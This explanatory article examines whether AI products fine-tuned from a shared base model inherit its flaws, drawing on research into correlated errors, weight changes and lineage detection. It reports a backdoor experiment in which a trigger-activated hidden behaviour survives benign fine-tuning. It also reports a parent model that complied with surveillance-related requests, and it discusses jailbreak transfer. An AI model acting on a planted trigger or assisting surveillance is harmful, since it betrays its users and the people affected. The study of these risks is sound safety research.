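# Do fine-tuned products inherit the flaws of a shared base model?

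## Products built on a shared base model, and the argument that they fail together

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a model from scratch takes enormous amounts of computing power and text, so many companies that sell AI products start with a model that someone else has trained. They download it or rent access to it, then adapt it, for instance by training it further on legal work or by giving it standing instructions. Two products with different names and customers can therefore be built from the same original weights.

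A shared base model is a released model that several products start from. A derivative is a model made by further training or merging a base model. Derivatives of the same base model share abilities, which is why developers make them, but they may also share defects. That possibility matters to anyone who relies on more than one of them. For example, a law firm that drafts a contract with one AI product and checks it with another gains little if both make the same mistake in the same clause.

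### How a developer turns a base model into a product

The maker of a base model does the first training, called pretraining. The weights start out random, and the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, with a small correction to the weights after each batch. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Post-training then changes the weights further to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

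A developer who adopts the model can carry on training it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and in full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, define the operation exactly. Training begins at the parent's weights θ and looks for new weights that make this sum as small as possible:

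−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Each x is a prompt in the dataset, y is the answer the developer wants, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The sum includes only the developer's examples. If a habit of the base model never comes up in those examples, training may still change it as a side effect, but the formula has no term for it.

Full fine-tuning of a very large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. The developer freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64 (the shorter dimension of B and A), the two thin matrices together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. The adapter changes the weights the model uses, but W stays intact and the developer can remove the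 adapter.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can use it to update all the weights or only an adapter.

Merging makes a new model with no training at all, by arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the mainstream methods all amount to a weighted sum or something close to it. In the method known as task arithmetic the merged matrix is

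W = W₀ + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀)

where W₀ belongs to the base model, each Wᵢ to one of its derivatives, and λᵢ sets how much of that derivative's change to keep. However many derivatives go into such a merge, the base model's own weights remain in the sum.

System prompts and retrieval change only a model's input and leave its weights unchanged. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every user's message. Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the input. A shop's chatbot that consists of a rented model and a page of instructions has no weights of its own, so it inherits any defect in the base model's weights, although the new input may keep the defect from showing.

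### Products with the same parent

The best-documented case is probably Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, launched in March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor compared candidate base models on measures such as coding knowledge and chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. The product also has a system message and tools that search the user's code and the web, so it changes the model's input as well as its weights.

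Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in the output of Cursor's programming interface, and the co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. Even that much additional training does not settle how much of Kimi's behaviour remains, because a developer can spend any amount of compute on coding skill without addressing, for example, how the model handles political questions.

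Moonshot's next-generation model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and is already the base for products in both coding and law. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, post-trained SWE-2 from K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026) and used K3 again for SWE-2.1, released in November (*Introducing SWE-2.1*, 2026). Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, also started from K3. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes two months of reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, using a rank-64 adapter across the whole network. The trained model completed almost twice as many unseen legal tasks as plain K3, while its scores on tests of textbook legal knowledge held up. Harvey rightly presents this as a success, and it is also a small piece of evidence that what the training does not target tends to stay in the model.

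A product's brand name doesn't reliably show which base model it was built on. The smaller model in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) has a different base model from SWE-2: Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. So a customer who buys two coding models from Cognition may get two base models, while one who buys from Cognition and Harvey may get products built on the same one.

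### How common shared bases are

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download them. Bin Adil and Aamir counted 2.9 million model repositories there in July 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that the number had passed 3 million by the end of November. A publisher can name the model's parent in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier survey by Horwitz and colleagues, which Bin Adil and Aamir cite, found that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent, though that share may have changed since. Investigators can sometimes identify an undocumented parent by comparing the models' weights.

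Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common declared parent. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. 凤凰网 gives more than 170,000 for Qwen three months later, but Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the total was already above 300,000 in August. The sources presumably count derivatives differently.

None of these totals is a count of products. Many derivatives are only repackaged copies, such as versions with the weights stored at lower precision to fit on a smaller computer. Hardly anyone uses most of the rest. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the August report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The totals also omit products that consist of a rented model and a system prompt, because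 these leave no repository. The counts show that sharing a base is common, but not how much of the AI that people actually use goes back to any one model.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers often reserve "base model" for a raw checkpoint, meaning the weights saved at the end of pretraining. Companies use it for whatever released model they started from, which has usually had post-training as well. The Kimi family includes both kinds. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain a raw checkpoint, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion more tokens and adding modes for quick and extended answers. Cursor treats K2.5 as its base model, even though Moonshot had already built it into a finished model from a base of its own. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of an earlier Cognition model, also refers to a "Kimi K2.7 base" that had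 already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

Experiments also differ in which kind of base they use. Ogawa and colleagues put a pretrained model with no fine-tuning at the root of every family tree. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that can already follow instructions. A raw checkpoint has had no refusal training, so if two companies each teach it to refuse harmful requests, they may leave different gaps. If the shared checkpoint already refuses, both companies also inherit the gaps in its refusal training. A finding about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse) may therefore hold for one kind of base and not the other. Social biases learned from pretraining text are present in both kinds, unless post-training has removed them. "Shared base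 model" here covers either kind.

### The argument

The case for expecting these products to fail together has four premises:

1. Many products share a base model.
2. The base model's flaws survive adaptation.
3. The surviving flaws show on the same inputs in different products.
4. One event or one attacker can therefore reach many products at once.

The cases above show that products share bases, though how widely is uncertain. It is harder to show that a base model's flaws survive further training. Ogawa and colleagues treat it as known that a parent's vulnerabilities pass to its children. Zhan and colleagues tested this directly for one kind of flaw, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern (the trigger). They planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, then trained the model on harmless coding tasks, as an unsuspecting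 developer would. Before that training, the hidden behaviour appeared on every test input with the trigger. After fine-tuning it appeared on 20%, and reinforcement learning left it at 20%. The flaw therefore survived, much weakened, in a model well over a hundred times smaller than Kimi K2.5.

Cognition's results suggest that a product can shed a flaw of its base model. In a post on X about SWE-1.7, Cognition reported that the parent, Kimi K2.7, had carried out 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse on human-rights grounds, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy. According to Cognition's follow-up, the parent complied in all eight trials of one surveillance scenario and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Eight trials of one scenario, run by the vendor, are weak evidence, but the direction of the result is plausible. It is also compatible with the backdoor experiment,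 because Cognition knew about the flaw and trained against it, whereas the developer in that experiment did not know there was anything to remove. If this difference explains the results, the flaws most likely to survive in many products at once are the ones that none of the developers has noticed.

A flaw that survives in every product built on a base model may not make them all fail on the same inputs. Suppose two derivatives of a backdoored model each still misbehave on 20% of inputs that contain the trigger. If their failures are independent, both misbehave on 4% of these inputs (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the figure is 20%. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing only one derivative. They have separate measures for the overlap.

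For many products to fail at once, the same harmful input has to reach them. A trigger in a public code repository could reach Composer 2 and SWE-2, which both read code, without ever reaching a legal assistant. Filters and system prompts may also stop an input at one company and let it through at another. A shared base model makes simultaneous failure possible, but whether it happens depends largely on how each company deploys its product.

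There are two main rival views. One is that the data and rewards a developer adds downstream decide how a product behaves, so products with different training behave differently whatever base they started from. The other is that models resemble one another even without a common base, because their makers use similar text and methods, so switching to another base provides less independence than it seems to. Thinking Machines' Inkling shows how this resemblance could arise. It did not start from anyone else's weights, but 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, notes that Inkling's design largely follows that of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, and that the data for its first round of fine-tuning included text generated by Kimi K2.5.

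## Persistence, transfer and correlated failure: three different claims

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether products built on the same base model fail together, and each comes from a different comparison. Persistence means that a trait of the base model remains after adaptation, which researchers measure by testing the base model and then the derivative. Transfer means that an attack found on one model also works on another, whether or not the two are related. Correlated failure means that, across a set of inputs, two products fail on the same ones more often than independent products with the same failure rates would.

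None of these claims implies the others. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 test prompts, and two companies fine-tune it until each product fails on only 10. The flaw persists in both products at a third of its former rate. Both products might fail on the same 10 prompts, or one might fail on prompts 1 to 10 and the other on prompts 11 to 20, in which case they never fail together and no prompt that elicits a harmful answer from one does so from the other. Similarly, the size of a social bias can change while its pattern stays the same. A system prompt might halve a bias in every product and still leave the same groups worst off.

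Attacks can also transfer between products whose failures are uncorrelated. Suppose two products each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, independently of each other. An attacker who tries the first product's 100 successful prompts on the second can expect about 10 to work, because the second fails on a tenth of all prompts. A transfer rate therefore means little without the second product's failure rate on prompts that weren't selected by testing the first. Correlated failure doesn't require persistence either, because two models with different bases may both fail on questions that are hard for any model.

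### How often two products fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for joint failure. Score each product 1 on an input where it fails and 0 where it doesn't, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both products fail, minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of a score with mean p is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

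P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two products have the same failure rate p, this becomes

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two products that each fail on 10% of inputs both fail on 1% of them if their failures are independent (ρ = 0). If ρ = 0.8, both fail on 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.082, or 8.2%. If p is each product's failure rate, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is p + ρ(1 − p), which rises from 10% to 82%. A law firm that used the second product to check the first's contracts would miss a tenth of the first's mistakes in the independent case and about four fifths in the correlated one.

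The failure rates also limit the overlap. If one product fails on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%, they can fail together on at most 5%, compared with 0.5% if their failures were independent. Even if the worse product fails on every input where the better one fails, ρ is only about 0.69. A moderate ρ between products of unequal quality can therefore mean that the worse product shares all of the better one's failures.

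Choosing models whose errors are less correlated may not add much safety. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier (a probe). Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the joint error, the share of false claims that both models accepted, was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Correlation accounts for about half of the joint error, so lowering it by 0.1 reduces joint error by roughly one percentage point, while joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. For someone choosing a second model, its accuracy may matter more than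 its family. However, these results don't measure the effect of a shared base, because a family usually includes models of different sizes that have their own weights.

With more than two products, pairwise correlations can make simultaneous failure look rarer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average pairwise ρ of 0.46 between the errors of 15 leading models on a mix of 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 questions, or 3.3%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to that average predicted 0.11%. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the statistical model is designed to use the correlation between underlying continuous scores, which is larger than ρ between right-or-wrong outcomes. The paper still concludes that pairwise correlation understates how often all the models fail at once.

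### Failure rates and single outcomes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a product may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Each prompt then has a failure rate for each product, and researchers can correlate those rates across prompts. The result, r, is a different quantity from the ρ in the formula. For two products with the same average failure rate p, whose answers are sampled separately,

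ρ = r × s₁s₂ / (p(1 − p))

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two products' failure rates across prompts. If the rates hardly vary from prompt to prompt, ρ is small even when r is 1.

For example, suppose two products both fail 5% of the time on half of the prompts and 15% of the time on the other half. Their rates match on every prompt, so r = 1. Their average failure rate is 10%, but ρ is only about 0.03 and they fail together on 1.25% of attempts. Suppose instead that both always fail on the same tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Then r and the average failure rate are unchanged, but ρ = 1 and they fail together on 10% of attempts. An r close to 1 is therefore compatible with almost any amount of joint failure above the level expected if the products failed independently. This matters when reading *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*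 (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which correlates per-prompt rates estimated from 20 responses each.

Per-prompt rates also explain why products built separately can have correlated failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits the point to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software reliability. If some inputs are harder than others for every product, the products' failure rates have positive covariance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of programs that AI agents wrote to do the same job. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A positive ρ between two derivatives is therefore weak evidence about their base unless we know what ρ would be without a shared base.

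### Models with no common base

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors. It covers models released up to late 2024 on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
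|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 1/3 |

The random figure for Helm is a third because each question has three wrong options. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which traits went with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 0.066 higher for two models from the same company and 0.076 higher for two with the same architecture. On Helm, where architectures are often secret, sharing a company raised agreement by only 0.022. Two Helm models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average had agreement about 0.14 higher than two average ones, compared with 0.05 on Hugging Face. More accurate models from different companies therefore tended to make more similar mistakes, which fits the rival view that using a different base model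 adds little independence.

These agreement rates are not values of ρ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' main measure is the second. Two models could fail together no more often than chance and still pick the same wrong option every time they did. The distinction matters in practice because a user who compares two answers will notice a joint error if the answers differ, but two products that both comply with a harmful request have both failed, however different their replies. An appendix by Kim and colleagues counts shared wrong answers among all questions that at least one model got wrong, which combines both quantities. On Hugging Face, the additions for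 company and architecture were much the same, at 0.079 and 0.077.

The "same architecture" variable records whether two models have the same label, which is the name of the software class that Hugging Face uses to run them. The class describes how the layers fit together but doesn't identify the source of the weights, so two models can share a label without sharing a base model. Meta's Llama 3 models, Falcon3 from the Emirati institute TII and DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight chat model all have the label "LlamaForCausalLM", although their makers trained them separately. Related models can also have different labels. One model whose name marks it as a derivative of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium has a Mistral label, while Phi-3 Medium has its own. Since the sample includes many fine-tuned models, some pairs with the same label do share a base. The 0.076 figure mixes these with unrelated pairs, so it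 probably understates the effect of shared weights but can't measure it.

Some pairs of models make nearly all the same mistakes. When a Llama 3.2 vision model and the related Llama 3.1 text model were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Without better records of which models were built from which, nobody can say whether those two are related.

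Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the employers ranked applicants with randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the 20% were wrongly rejected. The share with no interviews was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, and much higher when every employer used the same model.

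Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the answers might have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

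However, both models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes, which alone raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias. Some of the 0.74 to 0.82 correlation must come from this effect, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

### Which baseline?

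Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this kind of doubt into a general objection. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the survey by Kim and colleagues. To call agreement excessive, a researcher needs a null model, meaning an account of how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues' null treats every wrong option as equally likely. Jo and colleagues substituted one that allows for the difficulty of each question, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

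Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They subtracted this probability from each actual result and correlated the differences. On the Helm data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This might mean that the models are independent apart from finding the same questions hard. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the fit counts the questions it affects as hard, leaving no correlation to detect. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared uncorrelated. As they added other companies' models to the sample, a correlation among OpenAI's models emerged. The same happened with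 simple income-prediction models that the researchers had built to be similar, so the choice of models matters as much as the choice of null.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null can account for any pattern of agreement. For example, if two products always fail together, a null in which each input is either impossible or trivial for both leaves no correlation to explain. Data alone therefore can't determine which null is right, so the researcher has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary.

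Some patterns remained under the richer null. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that overall accuracy and subject specialism did not explain. The models' provenance, including contributor and model family, matched the clusters better. This could reflect an effect of shared bases, but models in the same family often share data and training methods too.

The choice of null matters when someone blames a shared failure on the base model, because that is a claim about what would have happened with a different base. It hardly matters to a customer who relies on both products, since the failure does the same harm whatever its cause.

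The best answer comes from directly comparing pairs of derivatives that share a base with pairs that don't. A researcher takes two or more base models of similar ability, makes several derivatives of each with the same post-training, and runs them all on the same prompts. Hard prompts raise joint failure in both kinds of pair, so the difference between the two kinds shows how much the shared base adds. The derivatives need similar failure rates, because joint failure depends on p as well as ρ. The bases also need similar training data, or the difference will reflect the data as well as the weights. Chang and colleagues used this design for jailbreaks. The result may not carry over to other prompts or base models.

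### Shared components and the method of adaptation

Much of this work builds on the component-sharing hypothesis that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They predicted that if deployed systems share components, such as training data or a base model, more people will get a bad outcome from all of them. They measure this by dividing the observed rate at which all the systems fail together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. For the two products above that each fail on 10% of inputs, this ratio is 1 when ρ = 0 and 8.2 when ρ = 0.8.

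They first tested shared data, using small classifiers trained on German credit records and US census records. In one condition, the classifiers for different tasks were trained on the same people's records, and in the other, on separate samples of the same population. The classifiers with shared data usually failed together more often, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions.

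Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe a mechanism that could produce this result. A model may fail on an input because of chance events in its own training, which retraining with a new random seed may fix, or because the data lack the information any model would need to get it right. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a particular minority. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them all. Retraining on the same sample won't help, but a sample of 5,000 has only a 0.7% chance of missing them. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers. By analogy, a gap in a base model's pretraining data could affect all the models fine-tuned from it, unless a developer's own data filled the gap.

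Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some classifiers started from CLIP, a pretrained model for images and text, and others from random weights. The hypothesis predicts that the failures of classifiers with no shared base would overlap least, but they overlapped most. The researchers suggest that these classifiers, which had seen only the celebrity photographs, all picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protected its derivatives from them. A shared base can thus reduce joint failure if the alternative is for everyone to train on the same narrow data.

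Among the classifiers that did share CLIP, linear probing, which freezes the base model and trains only a small classifier on its output, led to more joint failure than fine-tuning did. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, which the researchers adapted to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. They also tried BitFit, which trains only the "bias" terms (constants added inside the network) and leaves 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged. Although BitFit changes almost as few of these weights as probing, which changes none, it led to about as much joint failure as full fine-tuning.

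The RoBERTa tasks had no inputs in common, so the researchers could only check whether the errors fell on text about the same gender. They did not test a different base for comparison, and their models were much smaller than those behind current products. Still, the BitFit result is a reason not to judge a derivative's independence by how many weights its developer changed, because training a small fraction of them may alter the model's behaviour as much as training them all.

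## What fine-tuning changes inside a model and what it leaves

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, and each training step changes it slightly. Which of the base model's behaviours remain depends more on the direction of those steps than on how many weights they change.

### A single training step

Let L be the loss, the sum over the developer's examples that fine-tuning makes as small as possible. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

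θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, developers use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight but work from the same gradient.

Now take a behaviour that never comes up in the examples, such as a false claim about a medicine, and let g(θ) be the probability that the model makes it when a user asks. After a small step, g changes by about

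−η ∇g(θ) · ∇L(θ)

If the weight changes that would affect g don't overlap with those that improve the developer's examples, the dot product is zero and the false claim stays. If they do overlap, g rises or falls as a side effect. Some overlap is likely, because a model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Fine-tuning therefore has little direct effect on a flaw outside the training data, but it can still change that flaw indirectly.

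In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems by reinforcement learning. At each step about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but rounding left about 99% of the weights the model computed with unchanged. The usual 16-bit number format, bfloat16, can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's own size, and most changes are smaller than that at the low learning rates of reinforcement learning. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, so some of them eventually change the weights the model computes with.

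A low-rank adapter restricts the direction of the update. For an input x, an adapted layer adds a constant times B(Ax) to the original layer's output, so the output is unchanged when Ax = 0. With a rank-64 adapter on a layer that takes 4,096 numbers, Ax is zero for at least 4,032 of the 4,096 independent input directions. The adapter still affects most real inputs, because they mix all the directions.

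### How few weights reinforcement learning moves

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged. After more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights still matched its base model's. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs, updating only those weights, they got almost the same models.

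These figures depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001, which can be a large change for a tiny weight. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a threshold proportional to each weight's size and found fewer unchanged weights, 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. So reinforcement learning disturbs a model's stored weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, but partly because some of its steps are too small to change the stored values.

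Fine-tuning may also change some of the same weights in products that share a base. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from one 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, two runs had both changed about 58% of the weights that either had changed, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Changes to the same weights may still have different effects. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from different reinforcement learning runs point in less similar directions than updates from supervised fine-tuning.

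### The shared low-loss region

Merging works because derivatives of one base model stay close enough together that their changes can often be combined. The merging formula given earlier uses the difference between each derivative's weights and the base model's, Wᵢ − W₀, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls a task vector. Subtracting a task vector from the base model's weights makes the model worse at that task, while adding the task vectors of several derivatives often gives a model that can do all their tasks.

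Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces one that works much worse than either. Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. For two models A and B, they compute the loss at every mixture αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, take the highest value, and subtract the average loss of A and B. A barrier near zero means that every model on the straight line between A and B works about as well as A and B do. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important reason language models have low barriers. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration, when the models had badly overfitted.

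Bin Adil and Aamir report that the derivatives people merge typically have weights with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But their task vectors, the changes fine-tuning made to the base weights, are nearly at right angles if they come from different training runs. Almost all the similarity between two such models' weights therefore comes from the base model.

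Models that don't share a base can also have a low barrier between them. The same network can be written in many ways, for instance by listing its neurons in a different order. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, rearranged separately trained language models without changing what they compute, and brought the barrier between medium-sized ones close to zero on Wikipedia text. Models derived from one base are already aligned and don't need this rearranging. A barrier is an average over ordinary text, so a low one doesn't show that a rare behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, stays the same all along the line between two models.

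### Similar internal representations

Each layer of a model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, measured how far fine-tuning changes these representations. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on each of three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800, which made 13 models including the original. They then ran 100 passages of web text through the models and compared the representations between pairs of models.

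One measure was the cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same passage, averaged over the passages. The other was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the whole set of passages is arranged. Put one model's representations in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in Y, and subtract each column's mean. In its common linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

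| Pairs compared | Average cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 13 related models | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some unrelated models match the related ones on CKA, and only the cosine separates the two groups cleanly, because each separately trained model has its own arbitrary coordinates. Two models can arrange the same texts in the same way and still have a cosine near zero, just as two accurate maps with different grids give different references for the same place. A low cosine is therefore no evidence that unrelated models have learned different things or make different mistakes. The high cosine among the 13 models shows that they kept the base model's coordinates, so a direction that encodes something in the base probably encodes it in the derivatives too. That is why attacks on the representations carried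 over among the 13. But the 13 were light adaptations of one small model, and their similarity on web text is weak evidence of how they behave on unusual inputs.

### Identifying a model's parent

Derivatives keep enough of their base model that investigators can often identify it. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models. They tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the base model, with eight candidates for each. The tool ranked the correct base model first every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached its threshold for reporting a match. The 13 included Code Llama, which Meta made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2. For one merge of three models, the tool estimated the mixing proportions to within 0.011 of the published ones.

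Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use a model's responses as well as its weights to test whether it descends from another model. They correctly identified 97% of related pairs in a Llama 3.1 family and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. When they removed 10% of the weights (pruning) before further fine-tuning, detection stayed at 98% or higher, but they tested this only on image classifiers and image generators. The signal weakens over generations. In a family of image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models scored below about 0.2.

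An investigator may be able to identify a model's parent without access to the weights. Ogawa and colleagues used only the probabilities that models assign to given answers, and picked the right parent 74% of the time in small family trees where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Their method relies on a child model still fitting the data that its parent was fine-tuned on. This is more relevant to inherited flaws than a match between weights, because it shows that a learned behaviour can persist through later training on something else.

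All of these methods can be evaded. Rotating or reordering a model's weights can defeat most of the direct comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had increased its layers from 32 to 48. Scores can also be hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7, but Huawei denied that its model was a derivative.

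Identifying a model's parent doesn't show that the model has inherited a particular flaw. The tool adds up faint traces of the parent across millions of weights, whereas a behaviour can depend on only a few directions in the model. One derivative of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool classed it as a compressed copy. Yet its makers had fine-tuned it to behave differently.

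### Traits that pass through unrelated data

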